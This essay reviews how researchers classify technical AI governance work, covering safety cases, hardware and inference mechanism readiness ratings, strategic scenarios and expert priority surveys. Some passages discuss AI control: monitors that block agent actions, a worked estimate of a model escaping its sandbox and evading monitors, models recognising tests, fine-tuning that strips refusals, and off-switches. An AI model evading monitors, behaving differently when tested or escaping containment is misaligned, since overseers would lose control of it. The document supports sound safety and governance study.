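The survey leaves out training a model to follow instructions, a central method of alignment. Usually, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and the developer trains a second model to predict these preferences, then adjusts the main model's weights so that its answers score higher. Reuel and Bucknall do ask about the preferences, including whether they are representative or neutral and how anyone could evaluate their quality. The field therefore includes research on whose preferences went into training but not the invention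 of better training procedures. This division is reasonable because a legislator may well care whose preferences a chatbot used by millions has learned.

The distinction between technical governance and AI safety becomes less convincing when the instructions are themselves rules. A clinic might instruct its chatbot never to recommend a dose. This is a company policy about AI, so it counts as governance, but its effect depends on how reliably the chatbot follows instructions. If compliance rises from 99% to 99.9%, then in 100,000 conversations where a patient asks for a dose, the number of breaches falls from 1,000 to 100. Few, if any, of the items in the survey's catalogue would do more to make the clinic's rule effective.

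The survey's wording could justify either including or excluding research on instruction-following. The scope statement covers work *aimed* at governance, which excludes instruction-following but also most research on fine-tuning attacks, which researchers probably pursued for the sake of safety. The footnote's criterion is whether work *supports* governance, and instruction-following meets it. The exclusion makes more sense as a division of labour, because alignment has its own surveys and including all of it would leave little room for chips, audits and standards.

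The monitoring of deployed systems also belongs partly to each field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes AI safety as alignment, interpretability and *control*, which means constraining the harmful behaviour of a model that may not be aligned. One form of control is a second model that checks an agent's actions and blocks suspicious ones. The survey's problem areas on deployment cover misuse by people, which may be detected with much the same software. But the attack on Hugging Face came from agents, not from people misusing them. A regulator investigating such an attack needs records of what the agents did and a reliable way to stop them, whichever field the engineers who build these tools belong to.

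### When safety becomes a condition

A *safety case* makes safety research part of a decision procedure. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the term for a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic published sketches of AI safety cases and thought a full one could run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, and suggested that the argument should ideally conclude with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

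In a much simplified example, a developer claims that a model will not escape during a training run. Its evidence suggests a 1% chance that the model tries, a 5% chance that the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the model runs) fails to hold it, and a 10% chance that the monitors miss the attempt. If these failures are independent, the chance of escape is one in 20,000. If any model clever enough to defeat the sandbox could also evade the monitors, the chance is one in 2,000. The 1% comes from alignment research and the 5% from security engineers. Whoever reviews the case has to judge whether the failures can be treated as independent and whether a one in 2,000 chance is acceptable.

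*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists what must improve before safety cases can inform decisions. The method for writing them is immature, nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and developers and regulators lack the capacity to review safety cases well. Developing new assurance techniques would mostly be safety research. Improving the method and providing competent reviewers would fall to governance, so a useful safety case needs both fields.

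Companies already had rules requiring safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with policies for keeping the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required sufficient safeguards before the release of any system with "High" capability, and during development for those rated "Critical".

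In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* made a more demanding proposal: to require structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it may be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because new levels of capability bring new complexity.

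The proposal combines technical governance with AI safety. The documentation for a training run would have to cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how the sandbox contains the model and how monitors watch it. 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure around these safeguards. A colleague who did not help write the safety case writes a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and the training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then each have a veto. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

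Reuel and Bucknall's distinction still applies here, but a single requirement can involve both fields. Under one of the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. Making a model behave the same whether or not it recognises a test is safety research, while choosing the threshold and measuring the behaviour well enough for a reviewer to rely on the figure are technical governance. So a rule that requires safety work doesn't turn all of that work into governance, but it does create a need for someone who can judge whether the work is good enough.

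The dissenting report may also answer a general objection to safety cases, described in the online post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, that asking people to build an argument for safety encourages motivated reasoning. The post quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking among researchers. An assigned critic helps to counter motivated reasoning and clarify thinking, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the run to succeed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought that full implementation would put the industry far ahead of where it was, though he wasn't sure it would be enough.

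By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and mandatory safety reviews before a model moved from research to internal use, and from there to the public. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a "Control Room" OpenAI has built that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It works from the shared infrastructure, so projects don't each need their own off switch. This partly supports the survey's line between technical governance and AI safety, because the tool doesn't make models behave better, but a veto would be much less effective without it.

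The same safeguards can also serve as legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, relates the company's safety practices to California's law and the European rules. Its foundation is still the company's Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, which would increase the overlap between safety practices and legal compliance.

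A later proposal from OpenAI shows how a safety condition can raise measurement problems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Altman and Brockman propose using *perplexity*, together with other evaluations, to determine when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. For example, a model that gives the actual next fragments of text a geometric mean probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

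Companies split text into fragments differently, so their models' perplexity scores can't be compared directly. Suppose one model divides a passage into 1,300 fragments and has a perplexity of 8. If another divides it into 1,000 and gives the whole passage the same probability, its perplexity is about 15, although it predicts the passage equally well. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, and better alignment research would not settle any of these problems.

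### Where other authors put the boundary

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also defines its field by aim, but draws the boundary very differently. Under its "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. A project to keep exported chips from a hostile army would count as AI safety, even though it makes no model safer. So would much of the work in Reuel and Bucknall's survey, because the survey excludes only work that *directly* improves a system's safety.

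The paper says many safety researchers would probably accept this definition but in practice treat some research on AI's harms as marginal to the field. It argues that the boundary matters because it affects research priorities and whose concerns are heard in institutional discussions. Similarly, a narrow boundary around technical governance helps readers find work on chips and audits, but it could lead a funder to treat instruction-following as irrelevant to rules that depend on it.

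Alignment researchers include some of the same work in their own field. *AI Alignment* (2023), which predates Reuel and Bucknall's survey, has a section on governance. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) distinguishes *forward alignment*, which makes systems safe through training and design, from *backward alignment*, which limits harm from imperfectly aligned systems through measures such as monitoring, adversarial evaluation and governance controls. Forward alignment is close to what Reuel and Bucknall exclude, and backward alignment overlaps heavily with their categories of assessment and security. The two schemes therefore divide the work in nearly the same place and differ mostly in what they call the second half.

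*Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) goes further and treats alignment as a matter of institutions too. It argues that "sociotechnical alignment" should take account of laws, organisations and economic incentives, because a system that does what its operator wants may still harm the public. That is a good reason not to equate obedience with safety. But if alignment includes legal frameworks, the word no longer distinguishes an engineer's work on a model from an official's decision about whether she may release it. Some agendas, such as Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), avoid the issue by listing technical and institutional questions together.

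*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) keeps alignment and governance distinct and adds *boundary design* between them. Alignment reduces how often systems act badly and how severe the results are, governance shapes incentives, standards and institutional authority, and boundary design prevents a local error from becoming irreversible on a large scale. The paper asks which actions nobody can undo, which mechanisms let a system extend its own permissions, and which institutions can still interrupt it in practice. Answering these questions takes engineers, and a developer could answer all of them without changing the model's weights.

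## Classifications by function and readiness

The 2024 survey collects unsolved problems, so it offers little help to an official deciding what to require next year. That official needs to know what specific mechanisms do and whether they can be used yet. Other researchers have listed mechanisms for parts of the field and explained what each one does, and the most recent lists also rate each mechanism's readiness.

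### Evidence for developers' claims

Four years before the survey, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended ten mechanisms to help people check what AI developers say about their work. Many companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies kept to them. The report defines a *verifiable claim* as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments, which is a looser standard than mathematical proof.

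| Kind | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party audits, red-team exercises, rewards for finding bias and safety flaws, sharing of AI incidents |
| Software | Audit trails, interpretability, privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Hardware | Secure chips, precise measurement of compute, computing power for academics |

All ten mechanisms serve the same purpose, so the headings group them by what they consist of. Verifying one claim may require all three kinds. For example, a translation company might say that none of its staff can read the documents its customers upload. A protected chip could prevent staff from accessing the documents, an audit trail could record which program handled them, and an outside auditor could check that the company uses both.

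Brundage and colleagues consider the institutional mechanisms fundamental, because people are ultimately responsible for how AI develops. Some of these mechanisms fall outside technical AI governance as Reuel and Bucknall define it. For example, a task force on how to pay for audits deals with an organisational process.

The 2020 report also gives a better reason for including academics' shortage of chips, which the survey awkwardly places under access. Brundage and colleagues treat academic computing as a means of verification, and want governments to pay for it so that people with no financial stake can repeat a company's work and test its claims.

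Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that verifiable claims have limits. A developer can more easily prove its system's score on one safety test than prove that the system is safe, and the second claim matters more to the public. People may not check a claim even when they can. If a claim turns out to be false, those it harmed may lack the power to make the company change anything, which is why Brundage and colleagues say regulation will be necessary.

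### Enforcement as a category

Ansari, of the University of Chester, made enforcement a separate category in the April 2026 taxonomy of hardware mechanisms. Ansari reviewed proposals from the policy and engineering literature, merged those that overlapped, and arrived at 20 mechanisms. Seven are for monitoring, which detects what people use compute for; six are for verification, which confirms claims about compute; and seven are for enforcement, which prevents or penalises violations.

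Suppose two countries agree to cap the size of training runs. Electricity meters might show that a data centre is drawing high power for weeks, as a large training run would. Inspectors could then visit to check the operator's explanation. If the operator had broken the cap, a cloud company could close the operator's account, or the operator's chips could slow to 1% of their normal speed when their licence expired.

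The 2024 survey puts tools of this last kind in different categories, with limits on combining chips under security and restrictions on released models under operationalization. Grouping them makes it easier to see who would hold power over whom. If chips need regularly renewed licences, whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's computers. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its member states and can't remotely disable their nuclear facilities. Some proposals would require a majority of governments to approve such a shutdown, but nobody has designed this in detail.

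The three categories overlap. Ansari's verification category includes chips that stop working when their licence expires and designs in which several governments must sign before a training run can start, although both are also means of enforcement. The enforcement category includes compute thresholds such as Europe's, but their immediate effect is to make companies report. Ways to stop a training run are split between two of the three categories.

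### How ready is the hardware?

Ansari rated the mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from *technology readiness levels*, a nine-step scale from basic idea to working system. Each rating reflects the mechanism's most advanced publicly documented state. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; workload classification for cooperative customers; rough power monitoring; trade data analysis | Physical inspection | Closing cloud accounts; export controls; reporting above a compute threshold; restrictions on chipmaking equipment |
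| Near-term | Workload classification that resists evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; power monitoring that singles out AI; software checks of chip location; chip registries | Remote certification using commercial chips | Limits on the size of clusters; full control of chip production |
| Requires R&D | Counters of operations on the chip; tamper-resistant location hardware | Workload certificates; proof of training; a separate processor that supervises the AI chip; remote certification that resists states | Off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by the chip |
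| Speculative | – | Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Networking limits built into chips; remote disablement, judged politically |

Nine of the 20 mechanisms appear twice because one version is more developed than another. Nine mechanisms have at least one deployable version, but physical inspection is the only verification mechanism among them.

The evidence behind the ratings varies. Workload classification rates highly because a classifier identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Its rating is lower for customers who disguise their work, because nobody has systematically tested that case. Off-switches rate poorly mostly because nobody has built one. One design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. Ansari suspects the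 blocks would need to be larger to withstand attempts to extract their secrets or disrupt their checks. Even if they were ten times as large, they would take up only 5% of the chip.

Ansari's main conclusion is that international treaties would depend most on the least mature mechanisms. Four of the six mechanisms that the paper puts at the core of treaty verification are among the least mature: operation counters, proof of training, supervising processors and off-switches. The other two, physical inspection and control of the chip supply chain, are at least partly usable now. A treaty could therefore begin with inspectors, though they can't watch every site continuously.

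The paper also warns that governments have little time to require new chip features. They can do so while only a few companies make advanced chips, a period Ansari expects to end around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. By one estimate the paper cites, developing on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely would take another four years. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, the new chips would be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034, so only the fastest schedules would meet the pessimistic deadline.

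These ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, made without consulting a panel of experts. They may miss progress that companies or intelligence agencies have kept secret. The scale also mixes engineering with politics in one case. Ansari rates remote disablement as speculative partly because importing countries would object, but gives export controls no political rating, although those countries object to them too.

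### The September ratings for inference

In September 2026, Ansari published a companion taxonomy for inference, with six mechanisms for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rates 15 of the 20 as currently deployable, including all seven enforcement mechanisms, which include output filters, request limits and account suspensions.

The high count partly reflects what the rating means. Ansari calls the scale identical to April's, but the definitions differ:

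| Rating | April: hardware | September: inference |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or production systems exist | A major provider uses the underlying technology commercially |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | The technology exists but needs integration or scaling up, in about 2 to 3 years |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Research exists but key parts are missing, for about 5 to 10 years |
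| Speculative | An idea with no clear route to implementation | An academic concept with no production version |

A prototype was enough for the top rating in April but not in September. However, the September rating covers only the underlying technology. For example, usage accounting rates as deployable because providers already count the text each customer sends and receives for billing, but a regulator would still need some assurance that providers were counting honestly.

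Ansari applies the September scale unevenly. Providers of some models could log which internal components handle each request, but they do not show customers these logs, which Ansari rates as near-term. Data centres also have meters that could help estimate the energy each request uses, and according to Ansari, only the providers' product decisions keep that information from customers. But Ansari rates energy monitoring as speculative, three steps below usage accounting and two below the component logs.

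The evidence comes from the product documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as of 22 May 2026. Ansari searched it by keyword rather than reading it all (Amazon's guide alone has about 4,800 pages). The documentation describes what the companies offer, but not how well their services work. It also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's Evals platform, one of the services cited for evaluation reporting, was due to shut down on 30 November.

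A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, chosen at random, and agreed with Ansari on five. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Chance alone would produce about 2.7 agreements here, so the raters achieved 2.3 of the other 4.3 possible, for a kappa of 0.53. The 0.74 in the paper's abstract comes from a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Ansari acknowledges that both figures are fragile because the second person rated so few mechanisms.

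Both disagreements concerned mechanisms that Ansari had rated currently deployable. The two kappa figures and the published ratings together imply that five of the seven sampled mechanisms had this rating and that the second rater agreed with it for only three. Five cases are too few to show how many of the fifteen would keep the rating in a full review, but the check supports the paper's headline count less than a kappa of 0.74 suggests.

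### Ready against whom?

Ansari also asks which adversaries each mechanism could stop. The paper considers developers, companies that deploy a model, users, and people who fine-tune the model, each at three levels of capability. That makes twelve kinds of adversary and 240 judgements. In 86 of these, the mechanism doesn't apply. Ansari judges the protection adequate in 38 of the remaining 154, or about a quarter.

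Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against an ordinary user, six against a moderately capable one and three against a state. None is adequate against a state that deploys the model itself, because it can use its own servers to avoid the provider's meters and filters. Ansari still gives request limits partial credit here, reasoning that the state would need the provider's platform to operate at commercial scale. If so, the provider could also meter the state's usage, but Ansari gives metering no credit. The second rater did not check these judgements.

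Fine-tuning is a particular problem for enforcement because a company can use it to remove a model's refusals, such as refusals to write malicious software. Separate software that blocks the model from running code would still work, unless the company controlled that software too. The provider could also close the company's account, but this would achieve nothing if the company ran the model on its own machines. Ansari's ratings of enforcement against fine-tuners mostly leave out these outside controls, so they may be too pessimistic for models that stay on a provider's platform.

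Ansari also compares the two taxonomies, matching nine inference mechanisms with hardware mechanisms that do roughly the same job, such as identity checks for customers who only send requests and for those who rent chips. Ansari argues that a regulator could get similar coverage at either stage, as long as developers can't easily replace training compute with inference compute. But they increasingly can, by letting a model make many attempts at a problem. Some of the pairs are also doubtful. For example, limiting a customer's requests is much weaker than disabling a chip in another country, because the customer can go to another provider.

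These taxonomies cover less than Reuel and Bucknall's 2024 survey. One is about compute and the other mostly about deployment, so neither offers much to a regulator concerned with training data. But they rate how ready each mechanism is, which the survey does not. Based on these ratings, Ansari advises governments to fund mechanisms that still require research, and not to pass laws that assume those mechanisms exist.

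### One certificate in four schemes

Suppose a chip issues a signed certificate that a given workload ran on it. Each scheme has a place for this mechanism:

| Scheme | Where the certificate belongs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Hardware, under secure chips and remote attestation | Not rated |
| Reuel and Bucknall, 2024 | Verification of compute, with the protected chip under security | Not rated |
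| Ansari, April 2026 | Verification, as workload attestation | Requires R&D |
| Ansari, September 2026 | Verification, as a certificate for each output | Requires R&D |

Brundage and colleagues note that in 2020 protected areas existed on ordinary processors but not on chips specialised for AI, and that chipmakers would have to pay for the security features again with every new design. If adding them to a design cost $50 million, the price of each chip would rise by $500 in a run of 100,000, but by $10,000 in a run of 5,000. Smaller chipmakers would therefore find it hardest to offer certificates.

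The survey's grid shows what kind of question the certificate can help answer. The certificate supports a claim about a particular chip but provides no information about chips the owner doesn't mention. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and produces certificates for 9,000 of them. The other 1,000 could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under four months. Officials would also need to know how many chips the owner has, which is a reason to keep registries and measure power use.

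The April taxonomy adds the problem of scale. Citing earlier work, Ansari reports that protected computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips. This was becoming out of date, since Asad and Grunseid measured protected training on an eight-chip machine in 2026. The largest training runs use thousands of chips, so the taxonomy's rating of workload certificates as requiring R&D is probably still fair. But the paper is inconsistent, because it also lists these certificates among the mechanisms for domestic regulation that are "either currently deployable or near-term".

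In September, Ansari distinguished certifying that a model runs in a protected environment, which is rated near-term, from attaching a certificate to every answer. Each certificate would tie the answer to the question, the model's weights and the state of the chip. Ansari says this second method has academic foundations but no production version. That almost exactly matches the paper's definition of "speculative", which is one step below the rating the method received.

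The two papers also disagree about whether companies could use certificates without a law. The April paper rated workload certificates a strong fit for industry self-regulation because companies can adopt them voluntarily. In September, Ansari judged both kinds of inference certificate impossible under self-regulation because companies that set their own rules can't provide an independent verifier. The answer depends largely on what the customer wants to know. A hospital that trusts the chipmaker can check the signature without any public authority and learn which program ran, but it would still need someone independent to tell it whether that program was safe to use.

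## Classifications by strategy, risk and expert priority

Readiness ratings can help officials find mechanisms they could use soon, but which ones they need depends on what they want to achieve or prevent. Several groups have organised the research around a goal or a risk.

### Four scenarios for advanced AI

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to prevent four kinds of catastrophe: humans losing control of AI, misuse by groups such as terrorists, war between great powers, and "lock-in", such as a permanent authoritarian regime. They name Reuel and Bucknall's survey among the earlier work most like their own, but they organise their roughly 400 technical and institutional research questions mainly by how governments might respond to advanced AI, and they rate the risks of each response.

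| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies lead, with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
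| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states slow one another down by threatening to disrupt AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The scenario can change what counts as solving a technical problem, which a bare list of open problems doesn't show. In the US National Project scenario, engineers would try to keep model weights and research secrets safe from every rival state, which is the aim of RAND's highest security level, SL5. In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to see one another's progress and interfere with it. SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders, might be about right, and a laboratory that reached SL5 could upset the balance between those governments.

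Other problems matter mainly in some scenarios. Barnett and Scher mark monitoring known computing power as important for the halt, the national project and mutual sabotage, but not for Light-Touch. For a halt, they also ask which chips governments would need to monitor. If the halt first covered training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and better methods cut the compute needed for an equally dangerous model to a third every year, about 4 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough after five years. 300 chips performing 10^15 operations a second could supply that in 16 days. Monitoring that began with a few very large data centres would then have to extend to clusters that fit in one room.

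The agenda divides the halt into three stages, with emergency measures against urgent threats first, then a short pause, then a moratorium that might last decades. Barnett and Scher label some questions as suited to government staff, some to AI developers, and some to a later date. They star the questions they think especially important, but these and their sub-questions make up about 40% of the projects, or roughly 160, so a funder would still have to choose among many.

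Their preference for a halt depends heavily on the premise that losing control is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. They refer readers to other work for the argument. Someone who worries only about misuse would find three of the four scenarios rated "Low" and have little reason to put questions about a halt first.

The ratings also leave out the chance of reaching each scenario. Suppose that a working halt carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, but that an attempt to arrange one succeeds only 30% of the time and otherwise leaves a 40% risk. Pursuing the halt then carries a 29.5% risk, and a less ambitious strategy with a reliable 25% risk would be safer. Barnett and Scher can reply that the ability to stop AI work would help in the other scenarios too, which would lower the 40%. They argue that even people who doubt the danger of extinction should want that ability, for example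 to counter terrorism. They accept that governments could abuse it for authoritarian ends, and expect careful design and multilateral enforcement to limit this.

### Security in three senses

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, by a large team led from China Telecom's AI institute, divides AI governance into three parts based on risks instead of strategies. *Intrinsic security* concerns whether the model itself behaves reliably, and covers deliberate attacks, unfamiliar conditions, invented facts and interpretability. *Derivative security* concerns harm that appears when people use a system, namely loss of privacy, bias and misuse. *Ethical security* covers rights, legal duties, accountability and effects on the economy.

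In Reuel and Bucknall's survey, security mainly means keeping unauthorized people out. Suppose a clinic's chatbot invents a dose and reveals a patient's HIV treatment to a stranger, and a court cannot tell whether the clinic or the developer is liable. For the Chinese team, these are failures of intrinsic, derivative and ethical security, respectively. Reuel and Bucknall would treat only the leak as a security problem. Testing for invented doses would be assessment, and liability is mostly a legal matter. Theft of model weights has no obvious place among the Chinese team's headings. A ministry could therefore spend its entire "AI security" budget on making chatbots more truthful and leave its models unprotected.

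The team also uses "governance" more broadly than Reuel and Bucknall do. The team's use of the term covers technologies that make models dependable, such as training a model to withstand attacks, while Reuel and Bucknall leave most such work to AI safety.

The team calls ethics a kind of security because failures to protect rights or assign responsibility can undermine social institutions. That claim about consequences is defensible, but using "security" this broadly makes the word less useful for telling problems apart. The boundary between the intrinsic and derivative categories is also blurred. Privacy counts as derivative because the harm falls on outsiders, even if the cause lies in the training data. A drug dose invented by a model also harms an outsider, but it counts as intrinsic because researchers study such errors mainly by examining the model.

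Sorting by risk helps an official see who probably has to act, whether engineers, the organisation using the system, or legislators and courts, but not where to begin. The team counted more than 8,000 papers on AI governance by the end of 2025, but publication counts show where researchers are working, not where the need is greatest. The team blames present failures on treating governance as an afterthought, which is a reason to start earlier on everything.

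### What scientists from rival countries could agree on

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) groups the research by when it helps. *Risk assessment* informs decisions about a system, *development* makes the system trustworthy, and *control* covers monitoring and intervention after deployment. A committee of eight drafted the document from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, including the 2024 survey, then revised it after participants commented.

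The document excludes policy research but includes many governance tools because they are technical. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated it in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, after a second meeting in May 2026. They added a fourth area, *societal resilience*, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough, and moved ecosystem monitoring from control to this new area.

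| Tool | Capacity in the 2024 survey | Area in the 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Secure facilities for outside evaluators | Access | Risk assessment |
| Open models that resist harmful modification | Security | Development |
| Chips that certify what they ran and where | Verification | Control, and again under societal resilience |
| Watermarks and detectors for AI content | Verification | Societal resilience |

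The Singapore Consensus (Bengio and colleagues) uses "verification" in the engineering sense of checking that a system meets its specification, while "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues) uses it to mean checking that a claim is true. A model could therefore be verified in the first sense even if the company that built it lies about which model its customers are using.

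The Consensus gives officials help that a list of open problems can't, through its idea of an *area of mutual interest*. This is research that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Bengio and colleagues include chip certification because it could let states prove they were keeping an agreement without revealing secrets. Barnett and Scher, by contrast, want controls on chips to enforce a halt. A diplomat can use the argument from mutual interest even with a government that thinks a halt is absurd.

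The second is the judgement that some problems don't mainly need more research, a point that catalogues of unsolved problems can miss. Bengio and colleagues arrange their priorities under seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, and mental health. On child safety, they find the science comparatively mature and say that the main constraints are standardisation, adoption and the need for safeguards that people can't easily remove. They also think that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A government that wants fewer sexual deepfakes of children might therefore do more by making companies use existing detectors than by funding new ones.

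However, the 2026 contributors included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Huawei as well as campaigners for stricter controls, so a proposal that any of these groups strongly opposed would probably have been softened or dropped. Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to rank them. Because the process used comments instead of votes, readers can't tell how many disagreed or about what. The Consensus is also weak evidence that the 2024 survey chose the right problems, since Bengio, Bucknall, Casper and Soder contributed to both.

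### Fifty-three experts and 105 research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, rates research priorities numerically. It lists 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security in 20 categories. The team invited 515 researchers to rate them, most of whom had published on these areas, and 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025.

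Respondents chose categories they knew and rated each area on two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The *importance* statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The *tractability* statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

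These are the top 15, with the number of ratings in brackets. The last column gives the closest capacity in the 2024 survey. These matches are approximate, and O'Brien and colleagues did not make them.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Closest capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | Ecosystem monitoring |
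| 2 | Tests of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | Assessment |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | Assessment |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | Partly security |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | Assessment |
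| 6 | Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | Assessment |
| 7 | Measuring how agents interact | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 | Assessment |
| 8 | Security among many agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 | Partly security |
| 9 | Estimating cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 | Ecosystem monitoring |
| 10 | Handling conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 | None |
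| 11 | Unexpected behaviour in groups of agents | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 | Assessment |
| 12 | How language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 | None |
| 13 | Checking interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 | Assessment |
| 14 | Evaluation methods | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 | Assessment |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 | None |

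Eight of the 15 fit under assessment, which also has the most example questions in the 2024 survey. None of the 15 fit under access, verification or operationalization. This is weak evidence that experts think those capacities unimportant, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and sociotechnical work and concentrated on measures on or around the model. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% gave computer science or machine learning and only 7% policy or governance. The category closest to verification, "accountability", covers audits and tracing AI output to its source. None of its areas is in the top 40, but the ranking omits 29 of the 105 areas because too few people rated them, so an area can be missing without having scored badly.

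The exact order is not very reliable. All three people who rated the importance of forecasting new abilities gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have dropped from first to third, and a 3 would have put it sixth. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the results are only directional.

O'Brien and colleagues say their published top 15 includes only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but the areas ranked eleventh and twelfth averaged less than 4 on tractability. Under the stated rule, research on transparency and communication between agents and research on accommodating several value systems at once would replace them.

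Comparisons between categories are even less reliable, because different people rated different categories. If specialists in evaluation are more optimistic than specialists in security, evaluation will rank higher for that reason alone. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable, which O'Brien and colleagues treat as a strong signal. But respondents rated their own specialities, and researchers who thought their field unimportant or hopeless would probably have left it.

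Strong agreement that an area would significantly reduce risk shows an expert's confidence but gives funders little information about the size of the reduction. Two areas could both score 5 even if one would prevent ten times as much harm as the other.

### How the budget changes the order

Much of the research that Reuel and Bucknall classify as security scored high on importance but low on tractability. Tighter access control for model weights averaged 4.75 for importance, the same as tests for deception, but only 2.75 for tractability, which put it 44th. Secure supply chains came 41st and encrypted storage of weights 31st. If a larger budget raised the tractability of access control to 4.25 and nothing else changed, access control would tie for third. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend spending less than $10 million over the first two years on evaluations, oversight tools and test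 environments for groups of agents, followed by three years of larger, coordinated security programmes.

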